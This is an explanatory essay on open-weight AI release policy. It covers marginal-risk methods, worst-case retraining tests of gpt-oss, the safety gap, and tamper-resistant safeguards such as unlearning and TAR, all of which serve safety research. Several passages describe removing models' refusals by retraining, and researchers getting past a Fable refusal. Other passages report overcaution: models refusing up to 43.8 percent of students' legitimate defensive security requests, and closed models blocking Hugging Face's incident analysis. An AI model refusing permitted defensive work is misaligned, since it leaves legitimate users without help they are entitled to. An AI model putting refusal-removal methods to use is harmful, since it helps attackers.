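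Suppose several developers each have a similar model, and publishing it would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each developer estimates this value with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single developer wrongly publishes 16 percent of the time, so the chance that at least one of N developers publishes is 1 − 0.84^N.

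| Developers able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

The harm in this example comes from letting each developer decide alone, even though nobody is greedy or careless and the average opinion is correct. It is worse when nobody can undo the decision. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that group members talk, vote, or require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of their model, where the step is as likely to be good as bad, the best cut-off for acting is an estimate of about 0.54 in a group of two and 1 in a group of four. A naive member would act on any estimate above zero.

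Real developers' errors aren't independent, because they run many of the same tests and read one another's reports. Ten developers may make only three or four separate judgements, which weakens the curse but also means they can all be wrong together. A bigger objection is that, as Bostrom and colleagues concede, the world might not be better off if people had always deferred to the group. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with access would probably have disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, bases its case against the idea mainly on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, and that earlier generations may have been too deferential for other reasons.

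DeepSeek's tiers show how the curse could work. A model that needs special approval today falls into the lowest tier as soon as any competitor publishes a stronger one. One optimistic developer can therefore loosen the release standard for DeepSeek and for anyone else who measures risk against what is already available.

### If others publish anyway

The most common reply is that restraint by some developers achieves little while others keep publishing. In June 2026, the US government was still debating how Anthropic should release its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models when Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which matched the agentic abilities of Anthropic's slightly older Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Uren (2026) reached the conclusion stated in the title of *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Mowshowitz favoured restriction but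 expected open models to reach the level of Mythos within a year.

The reply is strong against a developer that is behind, because withholding a weaker model protects almost nobody when a better one is already free to download. It is much weaker against the developer with the best open model, whose release would make something new available. If each developer in that position publishes because it expects someone else to do so soon, their expectations cause the releases they predict.

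Withholding a model's weights delays access even where others would catch up. Commey's model assumes that a well-resourced attacker takes about 1.05 years on average to get an equivalent model by other routes, such as theft or a rival's release, and that an ordinary defender takes about 1.43. After one year, 61 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have a substitute. Almost no opportunists with few resources would have one, so withholding would mostly stop them. These figures are illustrative. The estimate for opportunists also fits badly with the assumption that others would catch up, because if a rival publishes its weights, opportunists can download them on the same day as everyone else.

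So keeping dangerous models closed requires some way to bind developers who disagree. Laws can do that within one country. The White House reportedly plans to bring open-weight models into its testing framework once they reach Mythos's level of cyber capability, according to Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*. But Commey notes that American controls on chip exports can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained. Bostrom and colleagues argue that if everyone defers to national law, the curse returns between nations, and the most permissive country decides. Amodei accepts that safety testing would have to be global and include China to work, but thinks that might be possible for biological weapons because China has its own reasons to fear them.

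## The view that open release still protects more than it endangers

Many people who favour open weights accept that anyone can remove a model's refusals, but think publishing capable models still does more good than harm because most of the good doesn't depend on refusals. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter that Anthropic did not sign, concedes that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models is itself dangerous. Tse and colleagues describe similar benefits, but add that these "do not by themselves determine" whether a developer should release a specific model. That also depends on how much harm the release does and whether people could get the benefits another way.

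### Why defenders might gain more

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, makes this argument about cybersecurity. An attacker can use a capable model to find a flaw in a program, but the program's developers can use the same model to find and fix the flaw before they release the program. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more processors, and control the systems under attack. Saxe also expects defenders to adopt AI quickly because they are currently losing, while a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses.

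That last point applies only to skilled attackers. Unskilled attackers can't break into much today, so they may have the most to gain from a model that will explain everything. Defenders also have to act on what a model finds. Saxe's list of weaknesses that let attackers in includes exposed administration pages, missing second-factor logins and old software with publicly known flaws. Organisations didn't need AI to discover these, and many still haven't fixed them.

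Saxe's argument also supports wide access to capable models more than it supports publishing weights. Attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models because a company's staff may notice and block them, so Saxe would give defenders monitored access to the best closed models. An open model can become more useful to attackers than a closed one if they remove its safety training and train it further for attacks. Saxe admits that stronger American open models would help attackers, but favours releasing them because dependence on Chinese models seems worse.

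Saxe and the signers of the July letter draw their examples of defence from cybersecurity, and their argument applies poorly to biology. Amodei replied to the letter that broad access seemed at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders. His main example was that defence against a new virus is slow. The evidence that defenders gain is therefore fairly good for software but thin for biology, and a single set of weights may have abilities in both.

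### What Hugging Face's defenders used

Advocates often cite the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as proof that open models help defence. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attackers left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the security team wanted AI to help reconstruct what had happened. The team first tried closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. None of the attack data or the credentials in it left the company's systems.

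Andrew Ng, in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, called this a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made the same point to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*: "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Delangue's business depends on open models, as Forlini notes, but the company's account of its team's work is specific and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of open weights.

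The incident is good evidence that a defender may need a capable model that no outside company can switch off. It doesn't show that defenders need models without refusals, because Hugging Face names Z.ai's ordinary release and mentions no modification. GLM-5.2 had also been public for a month, and its usefulness doesn't show that the next, stronger model should be released too. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

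Developers of closed models could respond by giving verified incident responders access with fewer restrictions. That would help, but an organisation under attack at a weekend may not have time to apply. On the website of SANS, a security training organisation, Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the intrusion, advises security teams to test an open-weight model before they need one and not to treat an exception process as a fallback.

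### When refusals get in the way

Other defenders have had Hugging Face's problem. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests that students made to AI models during a competition in which they defended live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent overall, but 34.3 percent of requests about analysing malware and 43.8 percent of those about making a system harder to attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent, and Llama 3.3, the one open-weight model in the study, 6.6 percent.

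The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students explained that they had permission, and 11.6 percent of the rest. When the researchers removed the explanation from the refused requests, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent, so the explanation seems to have made refusal more likely, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. The study counts vague answers as refusals, along with outright ones. All three models date from 2024, and the results may not carry over to newer systems. The models refused none of the students' requests for log analysis, the task that Hugging Face couldn't get done.

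Security testers do much of what criminals do, but with the owner's permission. They write working attacks, imitate malware and look for ways around a defence, so a model that never refuses is useful to them for the same reasons it is useful to criminals. AI safety researchers need such models too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to examine what the model can do after hostile retraining, and Thinking Machines and Anthropic did this in their tests of modified copies. People who download modified models may have legitimate reasons, and a count of downloads can't show how many do.

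Testers can have an unrestricted model without everyone else having one. A laboratory can modify a copy for its own tests and keep it private, and a developer can offer testers a closed version that refuses less. Testers also rarely need help with biological weapons, but a model without refusals would attempt that as readily as anything else. Relying on vetted access would, however, exclude people whom a large company would never get round to approving, such as students, volunteers who maintain free software, and security staff in poorer countries.

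### The experts' letter of June 2026

After the US restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a second group objected that the restrictions hurt defenders. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that the trouble began when Amazon researchers got past one of Fable's refusals and had it identify flaws in code. Within three days of the order, roughly 100 security experts had signed the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. A day later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at nearly 150.

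The letter concerned limits on closed models. The signers asked the government to lift the export controls and to base any future regulation on open scientific evaluation. They did not ask Anthropic to publish its weights.

Their letter does lend some support to the case for open weights, because it is strong testimony that defenders need capable AI to find and fix flaws quickly. Many of the signers say they use open models for security audits every day. They also say that other models, including the Chinese open model Kimi 2.7, could reproduce the ability that alarmed the government. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's objections to the order and the July letter share the same reasoning, that restricting one kind of capable model takes the ability away only from people who follow the rules.

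However, the June signers wanted to restore an arrangement that relied on controls, and releasing the weights would remove those controls. They described Fable's protections as so aggressive that security professionals joked about them. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack, and before Fable's release Anthropic had offered those models only to vetted organisations. The signers also mention the strength of Chinese open models mainly as a reason for American defenders to hurry. Someone could therefore agree with the whole letter and still want Mythos 5 to stay closed.

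### Research that needs the weights

Outside researchers can't examine the activations of a closed model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) concludes that research into a model's internal mechanisms is impossible with a closed model and only sometimes possible with weights alone, since some questions also require the training data or code. A closed model's behavior is easier to study, but the results can be unreliable. A company may change a model without announcing it. On one test of whether numbers are prime, scores differed by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the company later withdraws the old version, nobody can repeat the experiment. Hidden instructions and filters also make it hard to tell whether an answer reflects the model itself.

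These are solid reasons to have open models to study, and they apply directly to safety research. Lambert and Xu (2026) go further in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, arguing that transparency makes open models safer because more engineers can find and correct faults. That argument comes from ordinary software, where a programmer can read the faulty line, but nobody can read billions of weights that way.

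Most of this research doesn't need the most capable models. Scientists can learn a great deal from models well below any dangerous level, and a developer could let selected outsiders study a stronger one on its own machines. But some behaviour may appear only in the strongest models, and a company that chooses who studies its models can exclude its critics. The needs of research are therefore a strong reason to keep some models open, but a weaker reason to release the strongest ones.

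### Closed models have weaknesses too

People also bypass the refusals of closed models, and some developers let customers retrain these models for a fee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a closed model that customers can retrain. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo to argue that restricting weights addresses one route to an unsafe model but does not fix the underlying weakness. The July letter adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

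The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that a closed model is safe, but it leaves out that only the developer of a closed model can still step in after a failure. In the Fable episode, Anthropic took the model offline, and the government lifted its controls on 30 June after the company added more safeguards, as the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports. Whether or not the order was justified, the whole process took less than three weeks.

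Gomes argues for safeguards in hardware rather than unrestricted release. These include chips that record training runs and limit unapproved workloads, under an international body with functions like those of the nuclear inspectorate. Such safeguards would preserve some control over published weights, but replacing the chips already in use would take years, and Gomes acknowledges that smaller models now run on ordinary computers.

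### Power and who gets a share of it

Some arguments for openness have little to do with security. Lambert and Xu compare open models to Linux, the free operating system that broke Windows' dominance, and see them as the only counterweight to Anthropic and OpenAI for start-ups and universities. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 case for caution, says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

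In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) argues that open models protect dissidents. A dissident who plans a protest with a closed model sends the plan to a company, and a government may demand it or a spy may steal it. Closed services also usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which many people under authoritarian governments don't have. A local model avoids both problems. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has equipped dozens of activists with AI assistants, but concedes that models small enough to run on a phone aren't yet powerful enough for that work.

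A free download doesn't distribute power evenly. Gomes reports that only 30 countries have public cloud regions with the processors that AI needs, and that the United States has about three quarters of the world's performance in large AI clusters. A country that downloads a model can adapt it, but still can't train the next one and depends on others to keep publishing. The dissident's government can also download the same model, and can afford more machines to run it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says that opening some models might enable acute misuse, while keeping others closed might concentrate a great deal of power. A model of the second kind would usually be enough for an activist or a small business.

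### If one country restricts its models

Users who lose access to one country's models can turn to another's. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are already Chinese, and wants the US to make safer open models a national priority. Lambert and Xu warn that American limits would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Saxe fears that models under Beijing's indirect influence could end up running commands on servers throughout the democratic world. In July, US senator Cotton (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary, concerned about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models.

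Some evidence suggests that developers compete for displaced users. When Washington restricted Fable and Mythos in June, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.2 with a statement regretting the sudden loss of access to frontier models. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) describes this as an overt attempt to turn the restriction into a selling point. The announcement shows that Z.ai hoped to attract these users, but it doesn't show how many moved. The restricted models were also closed.

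Even if users do move, that mainly affects which country's models they depend on, and it doesn't show that another open model would reduce misuse. An American developer that wants to win users back from Chinese open models has to offer something better. If its model is more capable, attackers get the improvement too. If it is only easier to trust, cheaper or better supported, it could attract legitimate users without giving attackers much that they don't already have. This argument is therefore strongest for models that are about as capable as the best open ones or slightly less so.

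## The view that a model should be judged as if it never refused

One position is that, because refusals are easy to remove, a developer should assume that someone will remove them from a published model, find out what the altered copy can do, and compare that with what people can already get elsewhere. The ease of removal doesn't by itself show that the model should stay closed or that publishing it would be safe. The objection to publishing is much weaker if the altered copy adds almost nothing dangerous, but if it adds a lot, it doesn't matter how reliably the original refuses.

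Thinking Machines tested its Inkling models in roughly this way before publishing them. Bengio and colleagues likewise write that open models need testing beyond the established methods for closed ones.

### What a release adds

The comparison with what people can already get is an estimate of marginal risk, H₁ − H₀, where H₁ is the expected harm from some kind of misuse after a release and H₀ is the expected harm without the release. Nobody can measure either quantity directly, so *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) divides the work into six steps. The table applies these steps to one of the paper's own examples, attackers who use AI to search software for flaws.

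| Step | Question | Searching software for flaws, as of early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | Attackers already have automatic search tools, and need only one flaw |
| 3. Existing defences | What limits the harm now? | Layers of protection, defenders' own searches, rewards for reporting flaws |
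| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of success with an open model; closed models might serve as well, since honest and hostile searches look alike |
| 5. Ease of defence | How could defenders adapt? | They can use the same models, and have better access to their own systems |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What could change the answer? | Defenders might lose their lead in tools or fail to invest in them, or better models might favour attack |

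Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. That was reasonable in early 2024, but it relied on the absence of known attacks and on defenders keeping the better tools. A company has since sold a modified open model for offensive security work, so anyone repeating the assessment would have to re-examine both conditions.

The same steps led to a very different conclusion for fake sexual images of real people. People had made such images with ordinary editing software for years, but open image models let people with little skill do it, and there were already victims. Kapoor and colleagues judged this marginal risk to be considerable and hard to defend against. So the method doesn't justify every release, although several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

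They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of the analysis. For example, an open model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so may a web search, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the model adds risk. The six studies therefore hadn't shown an increase in risk on their own, though the gaps didn't make them wrong or show that there was no increase.

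Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps cover only the kinds of misuse that somebody has thought of, and that the steps can't settle whether to publish a model because they don't weigh marginal risk against the benefits of a release.

Because attackers can remove the refusals, a developer who tests only the model it plans to publish will underestimate H₁.

### How much the refusals hide

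Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how large that error can be. They define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards. They tested five of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion weights, and five of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion.

A direct test would ask each model for real help with weapons and compare its replies with experts' answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could be dangerous in itself. Instead, they multiplied two scores:

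effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

For biology, accuracy is the share of correct answers to harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects relevant to biological weapons. The compliance rate is the share of 283 openly harmful requests that the model answers.

Accuracy rose from about 55 percent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 percent for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Removing them did raise compliance, from under 5 percent for most of the original models to as much as 95 percent. If compliance rose from 5 to 95 percent in both the smallest and the largest model, the smallest model's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The gap would be about 0.5 for the smallest model and almost 0.8 for the largest, only because the largest model knows more.

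The measured safety gap grew with size in both families. With safeguards in place, the scores stayed roughly flat, because the larger models were more capable but also refused more reliably. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was an exception, and complied fairly often even before anyone altered it. A developer who tested only the unaltered models would have seen little sign that the larger ones were more dangerous.

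The product of the two scores is a rough measure. With four answers to choose from, a model answering at random would be right a quarter of the time, and at 95 percent compliance it would score 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that models may also be worse at the harmful requests than at the harmless questions, in which case the product exaggerates the danger. They tested only two model families, neither with safeguards built to survive tampering. The result for the largest Llama model comes from retraining alone, because they couldn't apply the activation-level attack to a model that size.

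They also found that retraining typically lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The multiple-choice scores hadn't shown this drop. The 2024 activation-level attack left quality about the same, so someone who uses it may get a better copy than retraining would give, for about the same money.

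### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

A wealthy attacker could remove a model's refusals and also train it to be better at something dangerous. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried this on a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model before OpenAI published it in August 2025. They assumed the attacker had technical experts, suitable training material and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch.

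They made one copy that almost never refused and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They compared the biology results with three leading open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse. They compared the hacking results only with o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below its High level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

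| Test | How the retrained gpt-oss did |
|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Below o3, no clear difference from the open models |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting protocols that aren't online | Below o3, clearly above the open models |
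| Professional-level hacking challenges | Below o3, no clear gain from retraining |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No success without hints, for o3 either |

The test with long answers shows most clearly how refusals can mislead people about a model's ability. OpenAI's published model scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it beat the human experts' score of about 20 percent. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model search the web, so an attacker with far less than a million dollars could probably get much of the same result.

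The original model never refused any of the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mainly because of general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code in private, but not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

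OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier, and this finding contributed to its decision to release the model.

The three open models had no such retraining and would probably have scored higher with it, so gpt-oss may have added even less than the results suggest. But the comparison with o3 assumes that attackers can already get o3 to answer everything. If OpenAI's filters and monitoring stop most attackers, an open model slightly weaker than o3 still gives those attackers help they didn't have before.

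A company that tests its own product also has an interest in reassuring results. OpenAI did run further biology tests with SecureBio, an independent non-profit. In those tests, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

However, no test can establish the worst case. Wallace and colleagues note that they had little training material, and that better supporting software or further training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have improved the results. Attackers' methods will keep improving while the published weights remain available, so a result from August 2025 can't show what people will be able to do with the same weights in 2028.

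Few developers report such tests. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, gpt-oss was the only leading open model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it for harm. They also found no standard procedure for these tests, and warn that the lack of one could encourage developers to game them with superficial safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta published its most advanced models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

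### When small increases add up

Small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if every developer estimates marginal risk correctly. Suppose a test of dangerous ability runs from 0 to 100, serious danger begins at 60, and the best open model scores 40 with its refusals removed. Developers agree to release a model only if it scores at most 3 points above the best open model at the time. Seven releases could each follow this rule and together raise the best open model's score to 61.

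Bengio and colleagues raise this objection, and Wallace and colleagues apply it to releases like their own company's. They warn that a series of releases could take open models to High or beyond "even without any clear step change improvements". gpt-oss added little to what other open models could do, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out that the best models, open ones included, were already within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on its test of practical biological knowledge.

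An absolute limit, such as publishing no model that scores above 60 without its refusals, would prevent the seventh release if every developer followed it. But once one developer ignored it, the limit would block later models that added nothing to the danger, and people would lose the benefits of those models. Comparing every new model with the open models available on a fixed date has the same drawback. A workable rule probably needs an absolute limit for the leading developer and a marginal test for everyone else. That would put most of the burden on the leader, whose release matters most.

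### Lower thresholds for open models

The guide by Tse and colleagues turns this position into a procedure. It asks a developer to consider four dimensions together:

- Deployment environment: where people will run the model, and who will oversee it.
- Threat source: who or what might cause harm with it.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do without its safeguards.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

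A release crosses the threshold when the danger from the environment, the threat source and the capability together is more than society can absorb.

The guide also distinguishes four kinds of actor. Ordinary users don't change the weights, though they may use ready-made ways around the refusals. Skilled developers can alter a model on a single machine with public tools. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build larger systems around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's. Published weights are available to all four groups, whereas a closed service can try to exclude some of them.

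Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it, and to set its capability threshold lower than a closed model's. An ability that would be acceptable behind a company's own service may be unacceptable in a model that anyone can download. The judgement puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
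| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from modified copies | Publish the weights, with documentation and what monitoring is possible |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with added protections | Restrict access or widen it in steps |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example on biological threats | Suspend or postpone release |

In principle, a defence that survived tampering could move a model from yellow to green. But if a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, other people have to limit the damage.

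The guide gives no figure for how much lower the thresholds should be. Developers make an overall judgement instead of testing each dimension separately, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. Resilience is especially hard to account for. Tse and colleagues say that the same ability may be acceptable in one society but not in another, yet published weights reach every country on the same day, so the standard would arguably have to suit the least prepared country.

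The guide's method for deciding how much testing a model needs also has a weakness. It recommends the most intensive checks for models that exceed the best closed ones, and only simplified checks for models well below them. But a model well behind the best closed model can still be the strongest that anyone can download, and simplified checks could then miss an increase in risk. Comparing new models with the best open model as well would avoid this.

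Z.AI, which wrote the guide with Concordia AI, publishes such models itself, including GLM-5.3, whose weights it released only after a period of vetted access and testing. Its involvement makes it more likely that developers could follow the procedure. But Z.AI also has a reason to prefer thresholds that its own models pass, and without published figures, outsiders can't check whether those models pass.

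### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act partly exempts open models, but their developers must still meet the main safety duties for models with systemic risk, meaning general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. According to Tse and colleagues, the Act's code of practice requires developers of these models, including open ones, to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections.

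The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Özcan and colleagues explain that it emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model, because developers can hardly monitor an open model after release. Its signatories include Mistral and OpenAI, which both publish open-weight models. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues expected full enforcement to begin in the middle of the year.

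These duties are close to the middle position, but "adversarial test" can mean several things. Testers who only try to trick an open model into answering learn less about it than they would from examining a copy that never refuses.

European rules may also apply to people who modify models. As Tse and colleagues summarise them, someone who changes a model becomes its "provider" if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing refusals barely changes what a model can do, but it may well change the risk, so it's unclear whether a hobbyist who modifies a very large model takes on a provider's duties. Regulators would have trouble enforcing those duties against an anonymous uploader.

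China's 2023 rules for generative AI services cover both open and closed models. When Özcan and colleagues reviewed them in July 2025, the rules dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for dangerous abilities.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, published the report in July 2024 and advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them for the time being. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

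A later order by Trump asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration completed a framework for these voluntary reviews in August 2026. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt open models, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) specified that the exemption covers those made by American companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government still hadn't published the framework in September, so the exemption is known only from press accounts.

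If those accounts are right, the United States asks to review closed models but not open ones, even though only closed models can be withdrawn or given more protections after release. The White House reportedly plans to include open models once they match Anthropic's Mythos at hacking. To know whether a model has reached that level, someone will have to test it without its refusals before the developer publishes it.

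## Can safeguards survive an attacker who holds the weights?

Developers have to test open models without refusals because an attacker who holds the weights can remove that safeguard. If someone built a safeguard that attackers couldn't remove, developers could leave it in place during testing, and some models that look too dangerous today might become safe to publish.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard durable if attackers can't remove it by changing the weights, or find it significantly harder to do so. "Significantly harder" is vague, and they point to how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. For a model, the closest equivalent to minutes is the number of training steps. In each step, the attacker's software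 runs a small batch of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly.

Researchers have tried two main approaches. The first is to train a finished model further so that retraining it for harm fails or backfires. The second is to keep dangerous text out of the training data so that the model learns little dangerous information in the first place.

### Unlearning

The simplest safeguard for a finished model would be to remove its hazardous knowledge. Unlearning methods attempt this by training the model to do badly on hazardous subjects and well on everything else, often by pushing its activations towards random noise when it processes hazardous text. Retraining can reverse most of the effect. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested two such methods on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The original model correctly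 answered 70.5 percent of multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons. Unlearning cut that to about 30 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, but after hostile retraining the scores averaged 61 percent for one method and 65 percent for the other.

Tse and colleagues conclude that unlearning obscures hazardous knowledge rather than removing it. They cite work in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples broke the best methods. They add that even perfect unlearning might not be enough for a strong model, since a user can supply the missing facts in the prompt.

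### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues wanted a safeguard that would survive retraining. Their method, TAR (for Tampering Attack Resistance), starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, and rehearses the attack over and over. Each round goes as follows:

1. The training software copies the model and retrains the copy for harm, as an attacker would, for 64 steps.
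2. It measures how harmful the attacked copy has become.
3. It works out which adjustment would have left the attacked copy safer, and applies that adjustment to the original weights.
4. It also adjusts the original weights to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

The aim of all this is the set of weights that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

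| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The weights of the model that the developer will publish |
| attack(θ) | The weights after a simulated attacker has retrained them |
| E | The average over the simulated attacks, which the software draws from a fixed set |
| L_TR | A penalty that is high when the attacked copy is harmful |
| D_TR | The hazardous material used to calculate that penalty |
| L_retain | A penalty that is high when the published model has lost ordinary ability |
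| D_retain | The harmless text used to calculate the second penalty |
| λ_TR, λ_retain | How much each penalty counts |

The second penalty has two parts, which measure how well the model predicts harmless text and how far its activations on that text have moved from their original values.

In the biology experiments, λ_TR was 4 and λ_retain was 1. Suppose a change to the weights would lower the first penalty by 0.5 and raise the second by 1.5 (both figures are invented). The sum would fall by 4 × 0.5 = 2 and rise by 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, a net fall of 0.5, so training would favour the change even though it makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. A developer can protect ordinary ability by raising λ_retain, but this usually weakens resistance.

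Step 3 is the hard one because an exact calculation would have to trace how each change to the original weights alters all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much computing. TAR approximates this by treating the attacker's changes as a fixed shift added to θ, so an adjustment that helps the attacked copy should roughly help the original too.

The choice of penalty also matters a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues found that an obvious choice, rewarding the defender whenever the attacker's training goes badly, blocked only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. For hazardous knowledge, they instead rewarded maximum uncertainty in the attacked copy's next-word predictions, which eventually hindered the attacker throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, they used a penalty that favors a refusal over a harmful answer in the attacked copy.

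They then tested the resulting model against up to 26 retraining attacks, including some unlike any used in its training. The table shows average scores on questions about hazardous knowledge, where guessing would score 25 percent.

| Subject | Original model | TAR model after attack | General knowledge, before and after adding TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
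| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

These results were much better than any earlier method's, but TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points. TAR mostly succeeded at keeping knowledge hidden, but it only slightly helped refusals survive retraining. After retraining, an ordinary Llama 3 model answered 72.5 percent of harmful requests and the TAR version answered 63.9 percent. TAR also lowered the model's score on a test of conversation from 8.1 to 6.3.

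### A model that breaks when someone misuses it

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method that prepares a model so that training it to be harmful also ruins its general abilities. An attacker may still succeed in retraining the model, but the aim is to make the result worthless.

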